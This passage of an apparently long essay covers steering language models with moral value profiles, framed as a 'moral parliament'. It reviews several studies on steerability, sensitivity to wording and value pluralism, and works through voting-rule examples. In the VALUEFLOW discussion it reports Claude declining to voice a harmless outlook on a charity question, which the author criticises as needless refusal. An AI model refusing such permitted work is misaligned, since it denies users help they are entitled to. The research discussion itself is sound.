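3. To score a new answer, Gemma 3 ranks it among five reference texts spread across the scale. It does this three times with different texts.
4. The program finds the score that makes those three rankings most probable.

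Steps 2 and 4 use the Plackett–Luce model, in which a text with score θᵢ ranks first in a group with probability

e^θᵢ / (e^θ₁ + … + e^θₖ).

The same formula then applies to the remaining texts for second place, and so on. An answer one point above a reference text should beat it about 73% of the time, and one three points above should beat it about 95%. The effect of steering is the score of the model's answer with a profile minus the score of its answer without one.

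Human annotators agreed with the scores 85.3% of the time about which of two texts was more supportive. Gemma 3 is both the judge and one of the ten models under test, which is a weakness, though replacing it with other judges changed the scores only modestly. A bigger limitation is that each value has its own scale. A 7 for power and a 7 for benevolence don't represent equal amounts of anything, so the scores can't show what share of the influence each value has, which is the problem of intertheoretic comparisons again. The scores do show whether a value moved in the requested direction, and whether it moved less when other values were in the prompt.

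### Which models and values move

The ten models fall into three groups.

| Steerability | Models | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Phi-4, Claude Sonnet 4 | Small shifts, especially when the prompt rejects a value |
| Moderate | Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss, Mistral Small 3.1 | Clear shifts upward, moderate shifts downward |
| Strong | Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4 | Large shifts in both directions |

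All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, so the groups are weak evidence of how their successors behave. Size doesn't explain the differences, since Claude Sonnet 4 is in the same group as Phi-4, which has only 14 billion parameters.

The values also differed in how they shifted with prompting. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Prompting for hedonism and most of the rights raised them, but prompting against them had little effect. Many of Schwartz's values and Ross's duties moved both ways. Security mostly moved down, because the models expressed it so strongly by default that it had little room to rise.

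*VALUEFLOW* also tried replacing the description with three short texts that the user had supposedly written or agreed with, so the model had to infer the user's values. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but the largest shifts became smaller.

Refusals were most common at −2. gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 4 refused relatively often, and Grok 4 seldom did. Claude often refused prompts to reject benevolence or universalism and Phi-4 rarely did, but both models were almost impossible to steer against those values. On the charity question, for example, when the prompt described a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, Claude declined to play the role. Phi-4 suggested dividing the money between the charity and the luxury, which still gives half the money to the option the rejected value favors. Seven models kept the luxury. Qwen3 gave the money away and explained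 this as a way of acting against the people it was close to.

A tester who counted only refusals would miss Phi-4's compromise, and one who recorded only the decision would misread Qwen3's donation as benevolence.

### Adding values together

*VALUEFLOW* next put two values in the same prompt, with targets of (+2, +2), (+2, +1), (+1, +2) and (−2, −2). When the values were similar, their effects roughly added up. Changing the targets from (+2, +1) to (+1, +2) shifted the emphasis from the first value to the second by about the amount expected from the targets.

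Opposed values, such as conformity and hedonism, did not combine this way. The models' responses tended to match the target for one value much more closely than the other. When both targets were −2, one value dropped sharply while the other fell only slightly or even rose. That combination is awkward but possible, as in a hermit who scorns both convention and comfort.

*VALUEFLOW* also steered some values through their component parts. This mostly had about the same effect as naming the value directly, except for conformity. A direct instruction to reject conformity left the average score at +4.7, which still supports it. When the prompt instead rejected two components of conformity, one about rules and one about relations with other people, the score fell to −1.7. For benevolence, the two methods gave similar results (−3.3 directly, and −3.7 through caring and dependability). For humility,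 direct rejection worked better, with a score of +2.5 compared with +4.0 through its parts. Two users with the same profile in mind may therefore get different answers if one writes "conformity" and the other writes out its components. However, the prompt with two components also contains two rejections instead of one, so this isn't a clean test of splitting an entry.

*VALUEFLOW* gave five values the targets +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2 in five different orders. The value at +2 dominated each time and largely determined how strongly the answers expressed the other four. Negative targets mostly weakened a value without making the model argue against it. When universalism was at +2 and benevolence at −2, benevolence ended near neutral. Conformity could fall even with a positive target if universalism was at +2.

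Some of this interference may come from the values themselves. A text that shows deep concern for all of humanity will usually also look benevolent to a judge, whatever level of benevolence the prompt specifies. To find out how much of the interference comes from the model, a tester could ask people to write answers for the same five targets and score those too. If human writers can't reach the targets either, the targets nearly contradict each other.

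Profiles with many values can still improve a model's predictions. *VALUEFLOW* used 5% of the data in an opinion survey to build profiles for 22 demographic groups, then had three models predict each group's most common answers. The profiles raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4, compared with a prompt that only named the group. Some categories got worse, including predictions by region for Phi-4 and GLM-4. Because one value dominates so strongly in the five-value test, it would be useful to repeat this experiment with only the highest value in each profile to see whether the other values affect accuracy.

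### Turning a rejected value into seats

One of the five-value prompts describes a person who strongly values pleasure (+2), weakly values achievement and power (+1 each), weakly rejects independence (−1) and strongly rejects excitement (−2). To compare a model's answers with a parliament's, we have to convert these targets into seat shares, but a party can't have a negative number of seats. At least three conversions seem reasonable.

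| Value | Target | Rejected values get no seats | Add 2 to every target | Opponents of a rejected value get seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | +2 | 50% | 36% | 29% |
| Achievement | +1 | 25% | 27% | 14% |
| Power | +1 | 25% | 27% | 14% |
| Independence | −1 | 0% | 9% | 14% against |
| Excitement | −2 | 0% | 0% | 29% against |

These parliaments can disagree. Suppose the person is choosing between a massage chair and a skydiving course, and the values score them as follows.

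| | Pleasure | Achievement | Power | Independence | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massage chair | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Skydiving course | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Under range voting, the parliament with no seats for rejected values prefers skydiving by 5.5 to 4.25, because the achievement delegates like the certificate and no delegate opposes excitement. Adding 2 to every target also selects skydiving, by 5.1 to 3.5. If opponents of rejected values get seats and score each option at 10 minus the value's own score, the chair wins by 6 to 3.7, which is the only result that makes sense for someone who strongly rejects excitement.

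Seating opponents works here because range voting adds up scores. A weight of −2 on a score s contributes −2s, while a weight of 2 on the opposite score, 10 − s, contributes 20 − 2s. The extra 20 is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect which one wins. Under other rules, seating opponents isn't exactly equivalent to a negative weight. Under plurality voting, an opponent of excitement would need a first choice, but a preference for dull options doesn't identify one. In a negotiation, opponents could also trade their votes for concessions elsewhere, while a weighted sum doesn't allow such trades.

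The *VALUEFLOW* results most resemble the parliament in which rejected values lose their seats. The +2 target dominated the −2 target, whereas the two would have had equal influence if opponents of a value held seats. A user who wants a model to avoid something may do better to ask for an opposing value, such as calm instead of "strongly rejects excitement", though *VALUEFLOW* didn't test this.

The published answers to this profile don't help to choose between the conversions. All six models whose answers appear in the paper kept the luxury when asked about the charity donation, and most cited pleasure as the main reason. A parliament with any of the three seatings would probably have kept the luxury too.

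### Seats that move without being reassigned

When a user increases one value, another may change as well. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, call such unrequested changes side effects. They measured them in a rewriting task with no moral content, using four attributes of a text: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They calculated all four with fixed formulas, so a large error can't come from an unreliable judge.

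Each attribute runs from 0 to 1, which makes every text a point in a four-dimensional goal space. Let z₀ be the original text's position, z* the position the user wants and ẑ the position of the model's rewrite. The steering error is the distance from ẑ to z*. Chang and colleagues split this error into two parts:

miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) / |z* − z₀|

side effects = (error at right angles to the requested direction) / |ẑ − z₀|

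Miscalibration means that the model moved too far or not far enough. The side-effect score, called orthogonality, is the proportion of the model's movement that was perpendicular to the requested change. It equals the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes.

The same measures work for a value profile. Suppose a parliament uses proportional chances voting and gives four views equal influence, and the user moves ten seats from deontology to utilitarianism.

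| View | Before | Requested | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 25 | 35 | 33 |
| Deontology | 25 | 15 | 19 |
| Care ethics | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Virtue ethics | 25 | 25 | 18 |

The user asked to move 10 seats from deontology to utilitarianism. Utilitarianism gained 8 and deontology lost 6, an average of 7, so miscalibration is 0.3. Care ethics gained 5 seats and virtue ethics lost 7, although the user hadn't asked to change either, and the side-effect score is 0.66. A tester who looked only at utilitarianism, as in a two-theory calibration test, would find 33 seats instead of 35 and conclude that the model was nearly perfect.

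Chang and colleagues ran 2,048 rewriting requests, each asking for changes to three of the four attributes and using words like "slightly" and "much" to indicate how far. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. But side effects remained high in every model family tested. The lowest median was 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees from the requested direction, so even that model's rewrites typically moved slightly further sideways than along it.

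When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read, it also made the text more formal. Difficult texts are often formal, but the formulas for difficulty and formality measure different things, and a writer can change one without the other. Requests that went against this pattern, such as harder to read but less formal, had an average error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 for requests that followed it. Moral values that often occur together, like loyalty and respect for authority, might also shift together. If so, a profile that raises one and lowers the other would be a harder test than one that raises or lowers both.

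Better prompts didn't solve the problem, even when they told the model to change nothing else. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one helped, but doubling the number of attempts never lowered the median error by more than 0.031.

Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding rewrites that came close to the target. They used only reading difficulty and formality, and asked the model to change one at a time.

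| Average | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training on the full error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| After training against side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training fixed most of the miscalibration, but side effects were slightly worse afterwards. The side-effect comparison favours the untrained model because it copied the original text in 13.2% of cases, and unchanged text has no side effects. The copying stopped after training. Penalising only side effects almost eliminated them, but the model's miscalibration was then larger than the change the user had asked for.

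On requests to change both attributes, training also closed the gap in side effects between combinations that follow the usual pattern and combinations that go against it. The average side-effect score rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for the usual combinations and fell from 0.330 to 0.317 for the unusual ones. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to control the attributes more independently, but most of the gap closed because the usual combinations got worse.

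### Seats the prompt can't empty

In the two-theory test, Vicuna behaved as if extra utilitarian delegates had joined the ones the user appointed. With several values, we can estimate how many such delegates there are and which views they support. Suppose a fraction b of the seats always follows the model's default profile d, and the rest follow the user's profile w. View i then has influence

(1 − b)wᵢ + b·dᵢ.

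If the user gives view i no weight, it still has an influence of b·dᵢ. A tester can set each view's weight to zero in turn and add up the influence each one keeps. The default shares dᵢ sum to 1, so the total is b. For example, if benevolence keeps 12% of the influence when its weight is zero, and the other views keep a total of 8% when each is tested the same way, then the user can't reassign 20% of the seats, and benevolence holds 60% of those.

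The user can correct for this within limits. Giving benevolence 30% of the influence takes a weight of (0.30 − 0.12)/0.80 = 22.5%, but giving it 5% would take a negative weight. The formula also assumes that influence rises in a straight line, which the step-shaped curves for two theories contradict, so the user should test the corrected weights.

*VALUEFLOW* suggests that some of these floors are high. Conformity stayed at +4.7 after a direct instruction to reject it, and Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed close to their default levels of benevolence regardless of the prompt.

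The prompt's influence also fades over a conversation, so the profile may need to be repeated. In another experiment, *VALUEFLOW* gave Gemma 3 and Qwen3 a target for benevolence at the start of a conversation and then asked 100 questions without repeating it. The scores drifted towards neutral, slightly faster when the target was −2 than when it was +2.

### What developers allow users to change

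Developers deliberately build in some of these leanings. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the company's public rules for its models on October 29, 2026. It organises them around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA also reports OpenAI as saying that current models don't yet fully follow the new version, so a tester can't assume a model behaves as the rules describe.

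*Model specification (artificial intelligence)* lists five levels of authority for the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody outside OpenAI can override root rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged in the new version. Users can still override user-level principles by saying so explicitly, and context alone can override a guideline. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, published before the update, gives two examples. A hard rule forbids helping a user make a bomb, but if a user asks to be insulted for fun, the model should generally comply despite a lower-level policy against abuse.

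These rules allow value profiles if the user asks for one. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can explicitly request a perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it predicts that the person would like to hear it. In an example that thezvi quotes, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should still report what both supporters and critics think. The model may, however, compare job offers using priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable working hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. A program that inferred a user's values from old messages and applied them without telling the user would break these rules, even if the profile was accurate.

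Thezvi describes Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models as emphasising character and virtue, and OpenAI's document as consisting of principles and rules of action. If training gives a model a character, a tester may see a default leaning across many answers, which is harder to trace to a particular rule than a refusal is.

The main argument for limits is that a model's answers can affect people who had no part in writing the profile. Kira's parliament decides what Kira eats, but a model whose profile strongly rejects benevolence might help its user deceive or injure someone else. *VALUEFLOW* warns that steering could amplify harmful ideologies. Real parliaments have similar limits, since many constitutions forbid certain laws no matter how large the majority.

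The objection is that whoever writes the limits decides in advance which views may have seats in the parliament. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) states that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. Respondents largely agreed with the company's rules, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to adopt, and majority agreement does little to protect a minority whose view the rules exclude.

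The objection's seriousness depends on whether a limit removes an option or a party. A rule against helping to build bombs removes one option, but every view keeps its seats on all other questions. The rule still disadvantages some views more than others. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, forbidding A would make C the best remaining option for Theory 1, so the theory's measured influence could never exceed 0.65, even if it held every seat. A tester should remove forbidden options before calculating what the parliament would decide, or the model will appear to ignore Theory 1's weight.

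Excluding a party gives its view no influence even when all the options are harmless. Claude's refusal in the charity question is an example. People may lawfully donate their money or spend it on themselves, but the model declined to speak for someone with that outlook at all. Protecting other people is a much weaker reason for a refusal like this, since the answer wasn't going to hurt anyone.

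## Separating useful context-sensitivity from sensitivity to wording

The tests so far mostly change the weights and measure how the answers respond. A tester can also keep the profile fixed and change the question. A parliament with fixed seats still answers different questions differently, so the tester first has to work out which changes to a question should affect the answer.

### Three meanings of "context-sensitive weights"

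A model might have context-sensitive weights because it takes a new profile from each user. If Kira's brother has more credence in Animal Welfare than Kira does, his parliament has a different w, in the earlier notation, and may choose a different dinner.

The phrase can also mean that a value matters more on some topics than on others. Honesty matters a lot when someone is writing a job reference and hardly at all when they are choosing kitchen paint. In a parliament, the honesty delegates keep the same seats on both questions but argue harder about the reference.

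Finally, an answer can change because someone reworded the question. The delegates vote on options, and a theory's evaluation of an option depends on the facts, so P(x, w) stays the same if the same facts are described in the third person or if option B is listed before option A. A model that changes its answer in these cases is not behaving like the parliament.

### When the seats may change with the topic

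A designer can also give the profile separate weights for questions about work, family and money. Whether this is legitimate depends on what the parliament's seats represent.

Context-sensitivity is natural when a value profile represents people's judgments. People probably mention parental responsibility more often in a dispute about childcare than in one about rent, and the profile should reflect that difference. A user might also prioritize honesty at work and kindness at home.

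Changing the seats from one topic to another is much harder to justify when they represent credences in moral theories. Utilitarianism is a claim about all acts, so a person who gives it 70% credence on questions about rent and 30% on questions about childcare has assigned two probabilities to the same claim. If its verdict on childcare seems monstrous, that may be a reason to lower their credence in utilitarianism, but then they should lower it for rent as well.

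Someone could reply that consequences matter more in public policy, and duties more in family life. That is itself a moral view, and it can hold seats. Suppose a parliament has 40 utilitarians, 30 Kantians and 30 delegates for this mixed view. When utilitarians and Kantians disagree, the mixed-view delegates side with the utilitarians on policy and with the Kantians on family matters, so the utilitarian option gets 70 votes on policy and 40 on family matters. The influence of utilitarian reasoning changes with the topic even though every party keeps the same number of seats.

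Changing the seats can also count the same thing twice. Under range voting, a theory whose scores are twice as far apart on questions about promises already has twice the influence on those questions. If the designer also doubles its seats there, it has four times the influence.

### Profiles drawn from people's reasons

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* changes the weights by topic to match people's judgments. Its dataset has 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each story to remove the forum's style. The dataset includes 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma, each with a verdict (acceptable or unacceptable) and a reason.

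The experimenters asked models about each dilemma once for every human judgment of it. They then compared the percentage of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the percentage of model answers that called it acceptable. The average gap was about 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 22 for a council that pooled answers from several models. The council matched people well when they agreed with one another, but its gap grew to about 30 points when opinion was almost evenly split, because models tended to give the same verdict every time.

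The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. The experimenters extracted 3,783 expressions of value from the human and model answers and grouped them into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. The two lists shared nine values and differed mainly in concentration. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

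Dynamic Moral Profiling, the paper's remedy, gives the model a different value profile on each run:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's reasons across all the dilemmas. The resulting shares form a general profile, G₀.
2. For each topic t, obtain a topic profile G_t from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter αG₀. A Dirichlet distribution produces random lists of shares that add up to 1. Here the lists average out to G₀, and a larger α keeps them closer to it.
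3. For a dilemma with N human judgments, draw N smaller profiles from G_t. Each might contain three values with weights that sum to 1, such as 0.5 for parental responsibility, 0.3 for care and 0.2 for honesty.
4. Put each small profile into a separate prompt, and ask for a verdict and a reason.
5. Compare the percentage of "acceptable" verdicts over the N runs with the percentage among people.

The prompt is the 60-value one described earlier, so any value missing from a small profile presumably scores 0.

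The experimenters set α to 10. If a value has a share p in G₀, the standard deviation of its share in a topic profile is √(p(1 − p)/(α + 1)). Autonomy has p = 0.055, so its standard deviation is about 6.9 percentage points. At α = 50, it would be about 3.2 points.

This method reduced the average gap from the council's 22 points to 8, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement. The ten most common values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Profiles built from six broad moral foundations instead of the 60 values brought no improvement.

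The drop was largest where people disagreed most, from 31 points to 5. But when the majority is between 50% and 60%, a program that always reports an even split will also miss by only about 5 points on average. Over the whole dataset, that program's average gap would be about 25 points, so the overall gap of 8 points is better evidence that the profiles carry useful information.

The main test probably overstates how well the method works, because the profiles came from people's reasons about the same dilemmas and α = 10 was the best of five settings on those dilemmas. On 300 new dilemmas, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, so 11 points is the safer estimate.

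It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from matching the profile to the topic. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* describes fitting a profile to each topic but gives no formula for using that topic's own data. The usual method adds the topic's value counts to αG₀. With thousands of counts, α would then hardly matter, yet the gap was 18.2 points at α = 1, 8.0 at α = 10 and 14.2 at α = 50. The poor result at α = 50, which keeps every topic close to the general profile, suggests that variation between topics helps. But variation might help even if the profiles had nothing to do with their topics. Swapping the profiles for childcare and rent dilemmas would separate these explanations.

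The larger problem for a user with a single value profile is that the experiment measures the spread of many answers, each from a different profile. This resembles drawing one perspective per run, except that each draw contains a few values. Nobody checked whether an answer written under a profile dominated by autonomy gave the verdict autonomy supports. As with Wu and Bodhwani's two swapped groups, the totals could match even if many answers did not reflect their profiles.

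In a separate test, the experimenters merged several profiles into one answer and showed it to 100 people alongside an ordinary answer. They rated the merged answers as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale), but preferred them in only 51.6% of comparisons.

### Choosing the values that seem relevant

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) selects values for each question from a pool of 31, including Schwartz's ten basic values, cultural dimensions such as individualism, and moral theories such as utilitarianism and deontology. A small language model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, scores each value's relevance to the question, and the six highest-scoring values are kept. Activation steering then produces a comment for each of the six, and a second model uses the comments to write a summary, answer from a requested perspective or estimate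 how opinions divide.

Zheng and colleagues tested the selection step by comparing it with always using Schwartz's ten values. The averages below cover six models on questions about health.

| Task | Ten fixed values | Six selected values | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant values covered in a summary | 36.3% | 36.7% | 4 of 6 |
| Accuracy when asked for one perspective | 50.4% | 52.6% | 5 of 6 |
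| Distance from the spread of human opinion (lower is better) | 0.251 | 0.222 | 6 of 6 |

Selection helped most with matching a population, which is also where changing the seats by topic is easiest to defend. The comparison is confounded, though, because the selected values came from a pool of 31 and the fixed set had only ten. Random selection from the same pool would be a better control. On one set of tasks that asked for a particular perspective, three of seven models were more accurate with a plain, unsteered prompt than with the whole system. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 67.7% with the plain prompt and 52.6% with the system.

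This kind of selection could badly misrepresent a user's credences. Deontology reached the top six on only 2% to 3% of inputs, while "harmfulness" did so on about half to two thirds. A user with 30% credence in deontology would therefore see it get no seats on almost every question. One input is about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer. The selected values include utilitarianism, virtue ethics and achievement, but not deontology, even though deontologists have views on acts like destroying someone's property for a good cause.

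The relevance score measures how a text relates to the name of a value. This may be a reasonable way to find the topics a commenter would raise, but a theory that judges every act can't be irrelevant to an act. At most, it can be indifferent between the options, in which case its delegates in a parliament would have little reason to push for any of them.

### How much the wording matters

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how easily models change their moral verdicts. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. Some versions had small surface edits, such as a remark about the weather. Others changed the point of view or added a persuasive line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and judged that all kept the original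 conflict.

Four models then gave verdicts, in which they could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. The experimenters also varied the instructions on a smaller sample. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (any disagreement in three runs) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
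| Surface edits | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Persuasive lines | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Point of view | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| Explanation before verdict | 21.0 | 13.0 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 22.8 |
| Same instructions, moved to the system message | 39.0 | 11.0 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 |
| No instructions, only the dilemma | 47.0 | 53.0 | 51.0 | 69.0 | 55.0 |

The system message is a separate part of the prompt that usually holds the developer's instructions. Moving the same words there changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, although the dilemma and the task stayed the same. The 55% in the last row is harder to interpret because another model had to classify free-form advice as one of the five verdicts. Two people who labelled a sample of that advice agreed only 66% of the time.

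Surface edits may have a small effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat them as harmless because 7.5% is below the 8.3% in the first row. The first row counts a dilemma if any of three runs disagrees. If only one of the three usually does, a single repeat would differ from the usual verdict only about 3% of the time. The effect of point of view is far too large for this difference to matter.

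Many of the changes were serious, with 58% of the changed verdicts across the rewritten stories moving the narrator from blamed to not blamed or the reverse. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one changed about 2.7 times as often as verdicts that blamed one side. Writing out long reasoning didn't solve the problem, since four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the smaller sample.

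A parliament wouldn't ignore all of the persuasive lines. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" gives a fact about the narrator's conduct, while "I don't think I did anything wrong here" gives only the narrator's opinion. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When the line about doing nothing wrong replaced his closing question about whether he was at fault, three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him.

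The retold stories in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* provide more evidence. On the original posts, the divergence between model and human answers was 0.12 when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator and above 0.35 when over 90% condemned the narrator. After GPT-4o-mini retold the posts, the divergences were 0.12 and 0.14. People who read the retellings and people who read the originals had 86% to 92% agreement on factual questions. Much of the models' sympathy for narrators therefore seems to have depended on how the narrators told their stories.

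None of these prompts contained a value profile, so we don't know whether adding one would make the verdicts steadier. The results do show how a test of profiles could mislead. If a tester raises a theory's weight from 60% to 70% and also moves the profile to the system message, the move alone could change more verdicts than the added weight.

### Rewordings that change the question

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that models contradict themselves in up to 78% of cases when they reason within one ethical theory. Three small models each answered 36 prompts, three for each combination of four scenarios and three theories (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics). Gemini and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, a formal language that can express what is obligatory or permitted, and the researchers checked each pair of answers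 for contradictions.

The 78% is seven contradictions in nine pairs, all from a single combination of deontology and a lie told to a mother with dementia. The individual results for the whole experiment add up to 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

Even this lower figure is a poor measure of sensitivity to wording. One of the dementia prompts describes lying to the mother as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, and the model must answer whether lying is morally correct. Another describes telling her the truth as "rigid adherence to a rule" at the expense of a duty to protect her, and the model must answer whether telling the truth is correct. The prompts concern opposite acts and mention different duties. They also never name deontology, so a model could reasonably answer without applying it.

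Some of the contradictions are also weak. In one, the morality of the lie depends on motives and consequences in Llama's first answer, and on weighing honesty against harm in its second. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as an inconsistency, but a person could easily hold both views. A better test would name the theory, ask about the same act each time and change only the phrasing.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varies facts that plausibly should matter. In each case, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, at one of four levels of severity, committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models answered three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. With variations in the descriptions, this made 1,296 prompts.

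All six models chose to report more often when the crime was serious and less often when the culprit was close to the witness. A parliament could produce both patterns without reassigning seats, because delegates for loyalty have more at stake when the culprit is the witness's brother, and delegates for fairness or care do when the victim ends up in hospital.

On average, the models favoured reporting in over 90% of cases when asked what was right or what they themselves would do, but predicted that people would report only about half the time. Closeness had a much larger effect on the predictions than on the other answers. These answers can differ without being inconsistent, because what people do and what they ought to do are different questions, but someone building a profile has to decide which one it describes. A profile fitted to people's behaviour might give loyalty more weight than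 one fitted to their moral judgments.

The 90% figure also shows the danger of choosing easy cases. When a model nearly always answers "report", neither the facts nor the wording can change its answer much, so it will look stable whether or not it is weighing anything.

### A test with the profile held fixed

A tester can separate useful context-sensitivity from sensitivity to wording by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the profile is 60% utilitarianism and 40% deontology. Ana has told her brother that she will help him move house on Saturday, and a food bank then asks her to replace a sick driver. Driving for the food bank scores 4 points higher under utilitarianism, and helping her brother scores 4 points higher under deontology. Under range voting, the food bank wins with a weighted advantage of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, against 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for her brother.

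Now suppose Ana had made a solemn promise instead of a casual remark. The consequences are the same, but deontology prefers helping the brother by 8 points, so helping the brother wins 3.2 to 2.4. Under plurality voting, the food bank wins in both cases because utilitarianism still has 60 seats. The right amount of context-sensitivity therefore depends on the voting rule.

The full test uses about 100 dilemmas in which the theories disagree and the model initially follows utilitarianism:

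1. Repeat each dilemma unchanged to measure ordinary variation between runs.
2. Change the wording but keep the facts, for example by retelling the story in the third person.
3. Restore the wording and change the order of the options, the order of the theories in the profile, or whether the explanation comes before the verdict. Test each of these separately.
4. Restore the order and change a fact that raises the stakes for deontology. Use scores to predict beforehand which verdicts should change.
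5. Change a fact so that utilitarianism agrees with deontology. Every verdict should now change, whatever the voting rule.

Changes in wording can't always be separated cleanly from changes in facts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that changing the point of view can alter how responsible someone seems. To check for this, the tester can show each version to a separate group of people. If the groups' verdicts differ too, the rewording probably changed something relevant, and the tester should discard it.

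These invented results show the percentage of verdicts that change:

| Change | Range-voting parliament | Plurality parliament | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Wording | 0 | 0 | 5 | 24 | 3 |
| Order | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 | 2 |
| Higher stakes for deontology | 30 | 0 | 27 | 25 | 2 |
| Utilitarianism changes sides | 100 | 100 | 96 | 70 | 97 |

Model X behaves like a parliament that uses range voting, provided its 27 changes are mostly among the 30 that the tester predicted. Model Z fits plurality voting. The last row rules out indifference to the facts as the explanation for its 2% in the fourth row.

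Model Y is evidence against the parliament. Rewording alone changes 24% of its verdicts, and adding a fact also changes the wording, so its 25% in the fourth row could be largely an effect of wording. A tester who varied only the facts might mistake it for sensitivity to stakes, because it is close to the predicted 30%. To avoid this mistake, the tester would have to check whether the changes favour deontology and occur in the predicted dilemmas.

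With 100 dilemmas, a rate of 24% is clearly above a baseline of 4%, but a rate of 8% could easily be chance. If the intended rule is proportional chances voting, two runs of the same dilemma with a 60:40 profile would give different verdicts 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the comparison needs adjusting. The tester should run each version many times and compare how often the model chooses the option that utilitarianism favours in the original dilemma. That share should stay near 60% when the wording, the order or the stakes change, and fall to zero when a change makes both theories favour the other option.

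## Testing for bargaining and vote trading

The tests so far treat each question separately. Weights can only settle questions one at a time, but delegates can also trade votes across questions. A parliament whose delegates trade votes may change its answer to one question when a second is added to the agenda, even though the seats and the facts stay the same.

### A trade between two issues

Suppose theory U, a form of utilitarianism, holds 60% of the seats and theory D, a form of deontology, holds 40%. Issue 1 is whether to tell a lie that would spare several people minor trouble. Issue 2 is whether to move a large donation from a local club to a much more effective charity. The theories disagree on both issues, and the table shows how much winning each issue is worth to each.

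| | Worth to U | Worth to D |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: the lie | 2 | 10 |
| Issue 2: the donation | 10 | 1 |

If the parliament settles each issue by a separate proportional lottery, U's expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.2 and D's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.4. If the delegates instead agree to trade votes, with U's voting against the lie and D's voting for the charity, each theory gets 10.

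The trade is possible only if the smaller party already has some power. Under plurality voting without deals, U wins both issues and gets 12, so D has nothing to offer it.

A weighted sum reaches the same result as the trade if the two theories' scores are comparable. D wins issue 1 by 4 (0.4 × 10) to 1.2 (0.6 × 2), and U wins issue 2 by 6 to 0.4. If all of D's scores are divided by ten, the weighted sum gives U both issues, by 1.2 to 0.4 and by 6 to 0.04. But the trade still benefits both sides, because D's delegates now expect 1 from the trade and 0.44 from the lotteries.

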